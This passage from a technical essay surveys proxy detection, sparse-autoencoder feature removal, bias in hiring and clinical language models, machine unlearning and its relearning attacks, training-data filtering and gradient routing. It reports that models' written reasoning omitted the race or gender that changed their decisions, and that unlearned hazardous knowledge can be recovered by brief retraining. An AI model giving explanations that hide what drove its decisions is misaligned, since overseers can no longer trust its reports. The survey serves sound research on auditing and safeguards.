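To measure how repair changes a model's predictions, they planted a known proxy. They trained one tree to predict students' grades and another to predict their alcohol consumption, then inserted the alcohol tree at random places in the grade tree. The algorithm found it every time. After repair, the share of students whose predictions changed rose in proportion to the planted proxy's influence, so removing a minor proxy changed few predictions. This measures agreement with the unrepaired model, which had been using alcohol consumption, so it doesn't show how much worse the repaired model is at predicting grades.

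### Which proxies to allow

The algorithm can't determine whether a proxy use is wrong. It counts the whole program as one of the program's steps, so it can flag even the authorised answer. In the earlier table of 1,000 members, buying nappies has an association of 0.33 with pregnancy, twice that of the step that was right four times in five. A perfect forecast of nappy purchases would therefore count as a proxy use under most reasonable thresholds. The stock team is allowed to use that forecast and the marketing team isn't, although the computation is identical.

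Datta and colleagues therefore leave the verdict to a person, whom they call a normative judgment oracle. The algorithm shows this person the step, and the program violates use privacy only if the person rejects it. The researchers played the part themselves in three case studies:

| Model | Protected information | Step that the algorithm found | Their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should see contraceptive advertisements, Indonesia | Religion | Low level of education | Potentially concerning |
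| Which students will get poor grades, Portugal | Alcohol use | Little time spent studying | Appropriate |
| Who should see credit card advertisements | Health | Number of children | Possibly inappropriate |
| The same, with a different target group | Health | Income of $33,315 or less | Justifiable |

Study time is relevant to grades, regardless of what it reveals about drinking. In the same model, the step first appeared together with the father's level of education. If the father's education alone had been the proxy, the researchers would have worried about a school inferring a pupil's drinking from family background. They needed to see the exact step to tell these cases apart, because the model's predictions could correlate with alcohol use in both.

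The law sometimes settles the question. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) apply the same method to discrimination. They note that US law doesn't treat hair style as a proxy for race, because people choose their hair style, even where it is highly correlated with race. Business necessity can excuse other proxies. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, but lenders' reviews have generally accepted them, and Sharma suggests setting thresholds by reference to the strength of such accepted features.

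Somebody also has to choose ε and δ, and a strict choice can flag harmless programs. The retailer that advertises to buyers of vitamins or beer has no step that matches pregnancy exactly. But if its program tests for vitamins and beer separately, the vitamin test alone has an association of 0.21 with pregnancy and an influence of 0.31. A threshold low enough to flag the step that is right 80% of the time also flags this test, and a reviewer would need to notice that the beer test balances it.

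### What the method assumes

The implementation covers linear models, decision trees, random forests and rule lists. Even these can be slow to check, because a linear model with a thousand products contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible partial sums, far too many to test one by one. The method can also miss a proxy spread across many expressions that each have little influence, because it usually considers one expression at a time.

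The auditor needs the program, representative data and each person's protected attribute. Datta and colleagues accept that a shop rarely records pregnancy, and that an auditor may have to infer it to stop the model from inferring it. They defend this by arguing that privacy depends on the purpose of an inference as well as its content. That is a reasonable reading of purpose limitation, but the auditor's inferences would probably still be health data under the GDPR and need their own exception.

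The method also assumes an honest operator. Datta and colleagues suggest that an internal auditor or a trusted third party apply it, partly to protect trade secrets. The assumption is reasonable for a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but much less so for an insurer that profits from the proxy.

Deep networks are harder still. An engineer could write one as a program in Datta and colleagues' language, but the program would be enormous, and its expressions would be sums over individual neurons that a human judge couldn't interpret. They expected networks to need new kinds of abstraction.

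### Readable features in a language model

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network computes internally, has produced one candidate. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's internal numbers x as a sum of features:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that feature for the current input, and b is a constant. The list of features is very long, but training makes almost all the strengths zero for any one input. Many of the remaining features respond to something a person can name, such as feminine pronouns. A feature can then serve as the step U.

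In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to remove a proxy they had not measured in advance. They trained a classifier on the internal numbers of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the result and found 67 that mattered. One researcher then read examples of text that activated each of these features and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and the team set those 55 to zero.

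The table shows the results on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The worst group is the one the classifier got wrong most often out of the four combinations of gender and profession, such as male nurses.

| | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
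| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column gives the share of biographies for which the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. After retraining, the classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data. Unlike the income model, the classifier didn't start using gender again when it was retrained, because the features stayed switched off.

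This method has the same structure as Datta and colleagues' method. The researchers measured each feature's influence, but relied on a person's interpretation of the feature instead of a measured association with Z. This removes the need for separate gender labels. It also means that one human judgement determines both what a feature represents and whether the classifier may use it. If the person misunderstands a feature, no measurement corrects the mistake.

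The experiment's conditions were favourable, because the model was tiny and the attribute leaves obvious traces in text. A later study, *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), repeated it with an autoencoder specialised for this kind of text and raised accuracy in the worst group by a further 12.5%. Progress since then has been hard to measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined a standard benchmark based on Marks and colleagues' experiment. The benchmark scores autoencoders by how much of a planted bias disappears when a tester removes the features most associated with it. Removing 500 features instead of ten raised one autoencoder's score only from 0.17 to 0.35. With 500 features removed, the scores fell as autoencoders trained, and on artificial data with known features, better autoencoders tended to score worse. The score is therefore not a reliable way for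 a company to choose an autoencoder for removing a proxy.

### Hiring decisions and medical notes

In their hiring study, Karvonen and Marks nearly closed the gaps in interview rates without an autoencoder. They moved every applicant to the midpoint between two groups, which is much like replacing a step with a constant. The choice of constant again mattered, since setting the position to zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Using the midpoint changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 percentage points in situations without bias.

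They also avoided the need for labelled CVs by basing their edits on invented scenarios, in which a name, a pronoun or an explicit statement signalled race or gender. These edits also worked on real CVs. Earlier edits by Nguyen and Tan had only about halved racial bias in two smaller models, and they transferred poorly from one style of prompt to another. The shop would find it harder to invent suitable examples, because making up a pregnant customer's purchase history requires knowing what pregnant customers buy, whereas anyone can write a sentence about a pregnant applicant.

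The study also shows why an auditor can't rely only on a model's explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the researchers changed only the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for such unmentioned biases in six models and three tasks. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women and all 21 racial or ethnic ones favoured minorities, as in the hiring study. Overcorrection during safety training may explain this, but the study has no direct evidence for it.

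Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two genders, without full job descriptions, and they list pregnancy among the attributes they did not examine. In medicine, which has been a harder test, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) searched two Gemma-2 models for autoencoder features that predict whether a hospital patient is Black, in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* Only 4.3% of the discharge notes mention race, but the best single feature predicted whether the patient was Black with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. The feature responded to "African American", and also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

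The feature could also affect decisions. When the researchers strengthened it, the share of patients classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. None of the models' explanations included race as a reason.

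Removing the feature worked well in a simple task where the model invented a typical patient with a given condition. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | Before | After an instruction to avoid stereotypes | After removing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

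Removing features largely failed in realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk of a condition from their notes. The researchers wrote the patient's race into otherwise identical notes and measured how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no". Its preference depended on race in all five tests. They then removed every race-related feature they could find, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This changed the model's preference by between 0.01% and 2.9%. The gap between Black and white patients stayed the same in three of the five tests and narrowed slightly in the other two, for example from 0.51 to about 0.46 for fibroids. Removing the features at five layers didn't help. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests, although it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

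This failure is serious because the method couldn't remove the effect of race even when the notes stated it outright, which should be easier than removing the effect of an attribute the model has to infer. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks race is spread across many features and mixed up with clinical concepts. If so, an auditor would have to decide whether a feature for, say, high blood pressure in pregnancy is medical knowledge or "race information in disguise". Datta and colleagues left the same judgement to a human, but here the human has no simple rule to examine, such as "studies less than two hours a week".

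In the hiring study, instructions failed and an internal edit worked, while in the medical study the results were mostly reversed. The studies differed in both their tasks and their edits. Karvonen and Marks changed the average difference between groups at every layer, whereas Ahsan and Wallace removed a handful of named features, mostly at one layer, and the rest of the network could still carry the same information. We can't tell from these two studies whether the difference in tasks or the difference in edits matters more.

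### Choosing the steps of a network

A decision tree's steps can be read directly, but an autoencoder's features belong to a second network trained to imitate the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that two networks can produce the same output by different methods, so the imitation may contain features and circuits that the original lacks. It may also omit parts of the original. The autoencoders in Marks and colleagues' study failed to reproduce between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's internal numbers, and a proxy in that remainder would have no feature to inspect.

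Some researchers now divide up the weights themselves. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's weight matrices into simple parts with separate functions. This includes the matrices in the attention layers, which move information between words and which earlier methods had struggled to split. According to the paper, the method will probably need further improvement for larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, did something similar for Qwen-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, and changed the model's behavior by editing the parts.

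Cao and colleagues point out that the same weights can be divided in more than one way, and they narrow the choice by tying each part to the features it reads or writes. The choice is critical because the verdict on proxy use depends on how the computation is divided into steps. One division might contain a part that tracks pregnancy, while another might spread the same information over a hundred parts, none of which reaches ε.

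A company that trains its own model can avoid some of this difficulty by training a simpler one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. The circuits that carried out simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and deleting a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on its task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the remaining weights in such models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models. A shop that trained its forecaster this way would have far fewer steps to test against pregnancy, though it would still need members whose pregnancies it knew about.

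## Unlearning data that should not have been used

Unlearning starts from the data that should not have been used, whereas removing a proxy changes what a model computes, whichever data it learned from. In the earlier example, the shop used the purchase histories of a thousand members despite their objections. The shop can delete those histories from its database in minutes, but unlearning also requires undoing their effect on the forecasting model's weights.

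### The retraining standard

The simplest way to unlearn is to delete the histories and train again from scratch. Researchers judge faster methods by how closely they match the result. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the data, so retraining twice gives two different models. A faster method therefore has to produce models with nearly the same probability distribution as retrained ones. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, state the usual definition, which comes from Neel and colleagues. For every set R of possible models,

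P(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε · P(unlearned model is in R) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, anything that happens with a probability of 10% under retraining happens with a probability of at most about 11% under unlearning. This also covers whatever marketing later computes from the weights.

The definition is adapted from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a trained model. If the shop had trained its model with differential privacy at ε = 0.1, it could leave the model unchanged after one member objected, because the model would already meet the definition. For a thousand objections, the standard guarantee weakens to ε = 100, which allows almost any difference between the model and one trained without those members' records.

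### Exact and certified unlearning

In 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues published the best-known method for reducing the computation needed for retraining. SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) divides the members into, say, 20 shards, trains a separate model on each, and averages the 20 forecasts. A member's history affects only one of the models. If she objects, the shop retrains that model on the rest of its shard, which takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. The shop can reduce this further by adding each shard's data in slices and storing a copy of the model before each slice, so that retraining can start from the last copy made before her history was added. The result is exact, because every model in the new system has trained only on permitted data.

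The savings shrink quickly as objections accumulate. Sixty objections scattered at random would affect about 19 of the 20 shards, and a thousand would almost certainly affect all of them. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which can make it worse at rare patterns. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this design can't be applied to a model that has already been trained, such as Llama 3, and that it is very expensive for generative AI.

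Certified removal, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2020, adjusts the existing weights instead. It suits linear models whose training loss has a single minimum. Deleting a record moves that minimum, and a formula from calculus estimates how far:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the deleted record's loss, and H measures how sharply the loss on the remaining records curves. Suppose a model's only weight is the average spending of five members, four of whom spend €1 and one €6. The weight is then €2. To delete the member who spends €6, the shop computes g = 2 − 6 = −4 and H = 4, and the new weight is 2 − 1 = €1, the average of the remaining four members.

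The formula is exact here because the loss is quadratic. For other losses it leaves a small error, which Guo and colleagues mask by adding random noise during training. The noise slightly reduces accuracy. The errors also add up over successive deletions, until the shop has to retrain. The proof relies on the loss having a simple shape, which it doesn't have in deep networks. Bogen and colleagues warn that when their assumptions fail, methods of this type may still work in practice but lose their guarantee.

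### Approximate methods for large models

Developers of large language models mostly unlearn data through brief extra training, which takes far less computation than retraining but comes with no proof that the data's influence is gone. Gradient ascent, one of the main methods defined in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), runs training in reverse on the texts to forget, making them less probable. Its objective does not stop this process when the texts reach the probability that a model retrained without them would assign.

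Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as the text being unlearned becomes less probable. Let r be the text's current probability divided by its original probability. In a simple version, the loss is 2 log(1 + r), and its gradient is 2r/(1 + r) times as strong as that of gradient ascent. This factor is 1 at the start and falls to about 0.02 once the text is a hundred times less probable.

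Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's internal numbers. For each word in a text to forget, it pushes the representation h towards a random vector u of a chosen length c by minimising

‖h − c·u‖²

Later layers then receive something close to noise. Developers usually train on other texts at the same time to protect the rest of the model's knowledge.

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) may suppress one wording of unwanted knowledge without removing the knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which both methods stopped models from generating the target answers. The models still produced paraphrases containing the same knowledge, because probability had shifted from the target answers to related sentences.

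### What a retrained model still infers

Suppose that the shop can afford to retrain and does so perfectly. Whether this changes the model's forecasts for the objectors depends on how far it had memorised their histories. Feldman's memorisation score, which Triantafillou and colleagues use, measures this for a single record:

P(correct on the record after training with it) − P(correct on the record after training without it)

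A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" gets a high score, because a model would call it a chair only if it had seen that label. An ordinary pregnant member gets a score near zero, because many other members buy the same things. If the records in a forget set have low scores and little effect on predictions for other people, even perfect unlearning barely changes the model.

Triantafillou and colleagues call this task "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour, so that the model matches one that never saw any example of it. The two tasks are the same only if the forget set contains every example of the behaviour. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a study of corrupted training data by Goel and colleagues, in which methods that worked when developers had found all the corrupted records failed badly when they had found only some.

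The shop would be in that position if it had run a baby club. Take the earlier example in which 50 of every 1,000 members are pregnant and spend €5 on nappies, everyone else spends €1, and the model sees only lotion purchases. Suppose that ten of the 50 joined the club and that they shop like the rest. The shop deletes every record labelled "pregnant", which means those ten, and retrains:

| Pregnant members deleted | Forecast for a lotion buyer | Forecast for anyone else | Total forecast for 1,000 members |
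|---|---|---|---|
| None | €2.20 | €1.09 | €1,200 |
| 10 of 50 | €2.02 | €1.07 | €1,166 |
| 25 of 50 | €1.71 | €1.04 | €1,111 |
| All 50 | €1.00 | €1.00 | €1,000 |

Lotion buyers still rank first until the shop has deleted every pregnant member's records, which would require identifying them all. After the deletion, the shop would also order too few nappies, because the thousand members actually spend €1,200 in total. Averaging pregnancy out removed the same difference between forecasts but kept the total correct.

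Real data show the same persistence. In *Distributional Unlearning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025) used a dataset in which 8.6% of comments contained any of five swear words. They deleted varying shares of those comments and retrained a classifier that detects toxic comments. It still caught about 88% of the toxic comments with those words until about 80% of the comments containing them had been deleted from the training data. At that point, the best way of choosing which comments to delete lowered the rate by nearly 20 percentage points. With random deletion, the rate fell to about 70% only when 95% of the comments had been deleted. In an image dataset, deleting the most distinctive half of the cat photographs halved a model's accuracy on cats, while random deletion had to remove 80% of them to have the same effect.

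The shop's situation is closer to random deletion, since members object for their own reasons. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) notes that removing a small random subset often fails because the group still influences the model through the remaining data.

Allouah and colleagues calculate what going further would cost. They measure forgetting by α, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the group to be forgotten to the edited data. This is the extra log-loss from describing the group with a model fitted to the edited data. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, deleting one group entirely gives α = K, the divergence between the two groups. Pushing α beyond K distorts the data the shop wants to keep by at least

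(√α − √K)²

If the groups' averages are one standard deviation apart, K is 0.5. Raising α to 2 then moves the kept data (1.41 − 0.71)² = 0.5 away from their original distribution, as far as the two groups were from each other. When pregnant members shop much like everyone else, K is small and even complete deletion achieves little.

Retraining without a group's data also doesn't stop representations from distinguishing its members. Song and Shmatikov's gender model could still reveal race after training on faces of only one race, presumably because it had learned general features of faces. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of unlearning, because a general ability like detecting edges may come from so many examples that there is no natural subset to delete. A model that has learned which products people buy together may have a similarly general ability that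 the shop cannot trace to the pregnant members' records.

### Removing a record, a fact or an inference

Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, which appears directly in a model's training data, from latent information, which consists of patterns the model learned across many records. Developers can delete observed information before training, but no list of records corresponds to a latent pattern. A member who objects could therefore ask the shop for several different things.

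If the customer asks the shop to remove her records, retraining is the right remedy, but the shop has to decide which records are hers. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photographs should cover family photographs, or pictures with the person in the background. The shop would similarly have to decide whether to include records from a card she shares with a partner.

She might instead want the model not to reveal one fact, such as her due date. Deleting her own records may not be enough if the fact also appears elsewhere, for instance in a message attached to her sister's gift order. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They collected passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) that a model could complete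 from the first 25, deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data, and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages word for word.

Many of the passages had survived as near-duplicates or shorter fragments, and others followed predictable patterns such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, only about 1% of the completions remained. So broad deletion can remove a specific text, as long as the developer finds its variants. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo-2-1B, which also completed a significant share of passages that had never appeared in full in its training data.

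Finally, she might ask that nobody be able to infer her pregnancy at all. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's data but with data about similar people. When a user enters the person's address and demographic details, the model generates an answer that reveals the person's health status. Deletion has worked as intended, and a wider search for copies of the person's data would not help, because the answer comes from other people's data and the user's prompt.

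Bogen and colleagues suggest that such inferences may be acceptable when the original problem was a lack of consent, as long as everyone whose data remain has properly consented. This is a reasonable answer to a deletion request, but it doesn't settle purpose limitation. If marketing uses the retrained model to look for pregnant members, it processes their current purchase histories for a forbidden purpose, even if every history in the training data was lawful. California's privacy regulators treat inferred information as personal information when a company uses it to build a profile.

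Bogen and colleagues consider suppressing outputs more appropriate than deleting data when the problem is what a model infers. The shop would then rely on the policy layer again, and a filter may need the sensitive information to recognise what it should block.

### Whether the knowledge is gone or hidden

After approximate unlearning, a model can give the right answers on a test and still contain the information that was supposed to be removed. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) examined this in *Erased, but Not Gone*, using image classifiers small enough to retrain many times. In their main experiment, they removed one of ten classes of photographs and compared models produced by seven unlearning methods with ten models retrained without that class.

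They compared representations with centred kernel alignment, which measures how much two models agree on which images resemble each other, with 1 meaning complete agreement. They then showed some of the models five images from the forgotten class and counted how many rounds of training these models needed to recognise that class 90% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | Similarity to retrained models | Rounds to relearn | Accuracy on other classes afterwards |
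|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.58 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.80 | 44–48, in 7 of 10 models | 36–58% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.60 | 25–35, in 3 of 3 runs | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0% | 0.63 | 15–16, in 2 of 3 runs | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 | 4–5, in 3 of 3 runs | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 | not reached in 3 runs | not applicable |

On images of the forgotten class, retrained models had similarity scores between 0.78 and 0.84 with one another, and the scores for all seven methods fell outside this range. SCRUB's model was even less similar to a retrained model than the original was, although its accuracy looked perfect.

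SSD and POUR-D provide the best evidence of hidden knowledge, since their models relearned the class much faster than retrained ones and remained fairly accurate on the other classes. SCRUB relearned fastest, but its accuracy on the other classes was then 0%, so it had probably begun to label almost everything as the forgotten class. Of the four methods, Amnesiac produced representations least similar to the retrained model's, yet its accuracy on the class did not recover. A model can therefore differ greatly from a retrained one without containing recoverable knowledge, perhaps because unlearning has damaged its representations of the class.

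Seven of the ten retrained models learned from only five images to recognise a class that had been left out of their training data. Their low accuracy on the other classes suggests that they overused the new label, but their existing features clearly helped somewhat. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) makes a similar comparison in an audit that tries to restore a forgotten class without any of the original images. The audit often succeeded, but only some unlearning methods produced models that recovered more of the class than a matching retrained model did. Without that comparison, an auditor could mistake a general ability for a trace of the deleted data.

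*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) scores unlearning by how slowly the model relearns the data. The score adds up how far the model's error is above its final level at each step of relearning, so slower relearning gives a higher score. To raise it, the paper's unlearning method combines gradient ascent with random noise in the weights. Under the retraining standard, however, a higher score is better only up to the level of a retrained model. Beyond that level, the model again differs from one that never saw the data.

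### Tests on language models

Retraining a large language model for comparison is too expensive, so researchers use a less direct test, which Deeb and Roger introduced in 2024. Researchers divide a set of facts into two parts that reveal as little as possible about each other, make the model unlearn both, and then teach it one part again. If the model also starts answering questions about the other part correctly, unlearning had hidden that knowledge instead of removing it. According to Xiao and colleagues, leading methods had recovery rates above 88% in the 2024 study.

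Xiao and colleagues applied this test to Llama-3.1-8B, using multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity on which guessing scores 25%. They also tested the model's general knowledge.

| Method | Cybersecurity after unlearning | Cybersecurity after relearning | General knowledge after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | not applicable | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
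| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

RMU hid nearly all the knowledge it seemed to remove, and it lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12 points. MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain layers perpendicular to the original ones, was just as easy to reverse.

Xiao and colleagues trace this to the way representations vary. A few directions account for most of the variation between texts, and ordinary unlearning mainly changes those. Relearning often reverses over 90% of the change along them. In their simplified theory, the share of the change that T steps of relearning reverse along a direction with variance σ² is about

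1 − exp(−kσ²T)

where k is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions before it computes the unlearning loss, so that training has to change the others.

Adding MCU alone lowered accuracy after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9% for RMU and from 55.8% to 52.0% for MLP Breaking. Most of the improvement in the table comes from CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from each training update. Adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy by another 5.6 points, to 31.6%. That is close to guessing, but no Llama has been retrained without the data to show how accurate a model would be if the data were truly removed, and a more determined attempt at relearning might recover more.

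Unlearning can also remove too much. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "proxy threat" in which a request to forget one entity damages the model's knowledge of another because their internal representations overlap. The threat does not depend on correlated data, and the two entities can be unrelated.

### Leaving the data out from the start

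A developer who knows in advance which information a model must not contain can filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured that knowledge with harmless exam questions on related topics. A list of keywords flagged about 8% of the documents. One version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, and another returned some of the harmless ones in the last stage of training, using a classifier. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

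The filtered models scored much lower on the biology questions and did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They withstood 10,000 steps of later training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training could withstand. Training on harmless Wikipedia text soon undid one of those methods but did not change the filtered models' lack of this knowledge. These results are much better evidence that the knowledge is absent than a low score after unlearning, because the filtered models had never seen most of the material.

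The filtered models could still use the information removed from their training data when somebody supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a thousand questions about research papers and put the passage containing the answer in the prompt, and the filtered models did well. Adding a method that disrupts internal representations reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model's weights private could take advantage of this ability by giving trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. The filter would keep the knowledge out of the model, and the company would use ordinary access control to limit who may add it.

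*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tried to prevent models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology. It found that models learn effectively from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents. Removing whole documents to catch these passages would also discard much useful text, so the researchers filtered individual tokens. *DETER* (November 2026) describes the same difficulty, in that filtered data still contain material that teaches the unwanted subject, and stricter filtering removes more of what the developer wants to keep. It instead alternates ordinary training with steps that suppress the unwanted capability.

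Filtering would be harder for the shop than for any of these developers. A filter can search for biology's technical vocabulary, but removing prenatal vitamins and nappies from purchase histories would leave combinations of everyday products that together indicate pregnancy. It would also stop the shop from forecasting nappy sales. The purchase history given to the model at prediction time also resembles the passages O'Brien and colleagues supplied, although it contains clues instead of a written answer. If the shop used a language model, filtering its customers' data would help even less, because the model could have learned from ordinary parenting advice which products pregnant women buy.

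## Dividing a model's weights by purpose

When a shop filters or unlearns data, every team loses access to what the model learns from it. Some newer designs keep the information in the model but let only certain requests reach it. They divide the weights into parts so that an engineer can switch off one part and leave the rest running.

### Limiting how much of each layer runs

*No More, No Less* applies the principle of least privilege to language models using three components. A monitor collects signals about a request, such as its text or the user's role. An allocator converts those signals into a privilege level, g. An enforcer limits the model's weight matrices to that level while the request runs.

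The enforcer works because a weight matrix can be written as a product of two others, BA. At level g it uses only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

W(g) = B_g A_g = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Each row a computes one combination of the layer's inputs, and the matching column b carries it to the layer's output. Raising the privilege level g adds combinations without removing any, and the highest level restores the full model. Removing components from a trained model without further training ruins its predictions, so in every training step the researchers fine-tuned the model both at full privilege and at a randomly chosen lower level.

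Suppose a layer in the shop's model receives a member's spending on nappies and on lotion. Its first component passes on the sum of the two amounts, and its second passes on the difference. At g = 2, later layers can work out both amounts. At g = 1, they get only the sum, but pregnant members buy more of both products, so ranking members by the sum still puts most of the pregnant ones near the top. Lowering g reduces the detail a layer can pass on, but may not remove the protected information.

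The first experiments tested three small models on puzzles such as deciding whether one string of letters contains another. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the lowest level used 6% of the components and kept 78% of the full model's accuracy on that puzzle. An allocator that started with a low g and raised it whenever the model was unsure kept 90% of the accuracy while using 20% of the components on average. Llama-3.2-1B kept 97% of its full accuracy even at the lowest level.

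To suppress a chosen subject, the researchers lowered g in only some of a model's feedforward layers, which process each word separately. They searched for settings that reduced accuracy on exam questions in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together. The search penalised any loss of more than one percentage point in the other subjects, which included physics and mathematics. It found settings that suppressed these subjects with little effect on the rest. The researchers warn, however, that no level corresponds to a particular kind of knowledge, and that fine-tuning or persistent prompting may recover the suppressed knowledge.

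One experiment tested whether the information was gone or only hidden. The researchers told Pythia-1B to write a poem about the moon instead of judging whether a string of brackets was balanced. At g = 512 and above, a linear probe could still read the correct judgement from the last layer. At g = 64 and below, the probe did little better than chance, but the model could no longer do the task even when asked normally. The shop needs pregnancy to become unreadable while the forecast still works, which this experiment doesn't test. The researchers did not probe the models in which chemistry was suppressed, or check whether a model could still infer a personal attribute from correlated inputs.

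### Routing what a model learns

Choosing components after training is difficult because ordinary training spreads each piece of knowledge over many weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls where knowledge goes while the model is learning it. The engineer labels some of the training data and reserves part of the network for it. The whole network makes a prediction on each labelled example, but a mask blocks the resulting corrections to weights outside the reserved part. After training, the engineer can delete that part.

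Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, apply the mask to the weights directly. Each weight then changes by

−(learning rate) × m × gradient

where m is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. In the 2024 version, which masks the signals between layers, labelled data can still change some of the shared weights. Shilov and colleagues also switch the reserved part off for some ordinary examples, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.

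Routing has an advantage over filtering when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from stories about forests and trees. When they labelled only some of those stories, routing removed more than filtering did, although the model also became worse at other stories. They say routing probably removed more because of an effect they call absorption. The labelled stories build useful features in the reserved part of the network, and those features also help the model predict unlabelled forest stories. Training therefore pushes the rest of the network less towards learning the same thing.

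Shilov and colleagues measured how much a model learns outside its reserved part when some data is unlabelled. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with the Spanish routed to the reserved part, and left a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This share was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

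The newest version can switch several subjects on or off separately. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each restricted subject to every feedforward layer, next to a core that is always on. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Four modules give 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering needs a separate model for each combination. Switching several modules on together didn't reduce performance.

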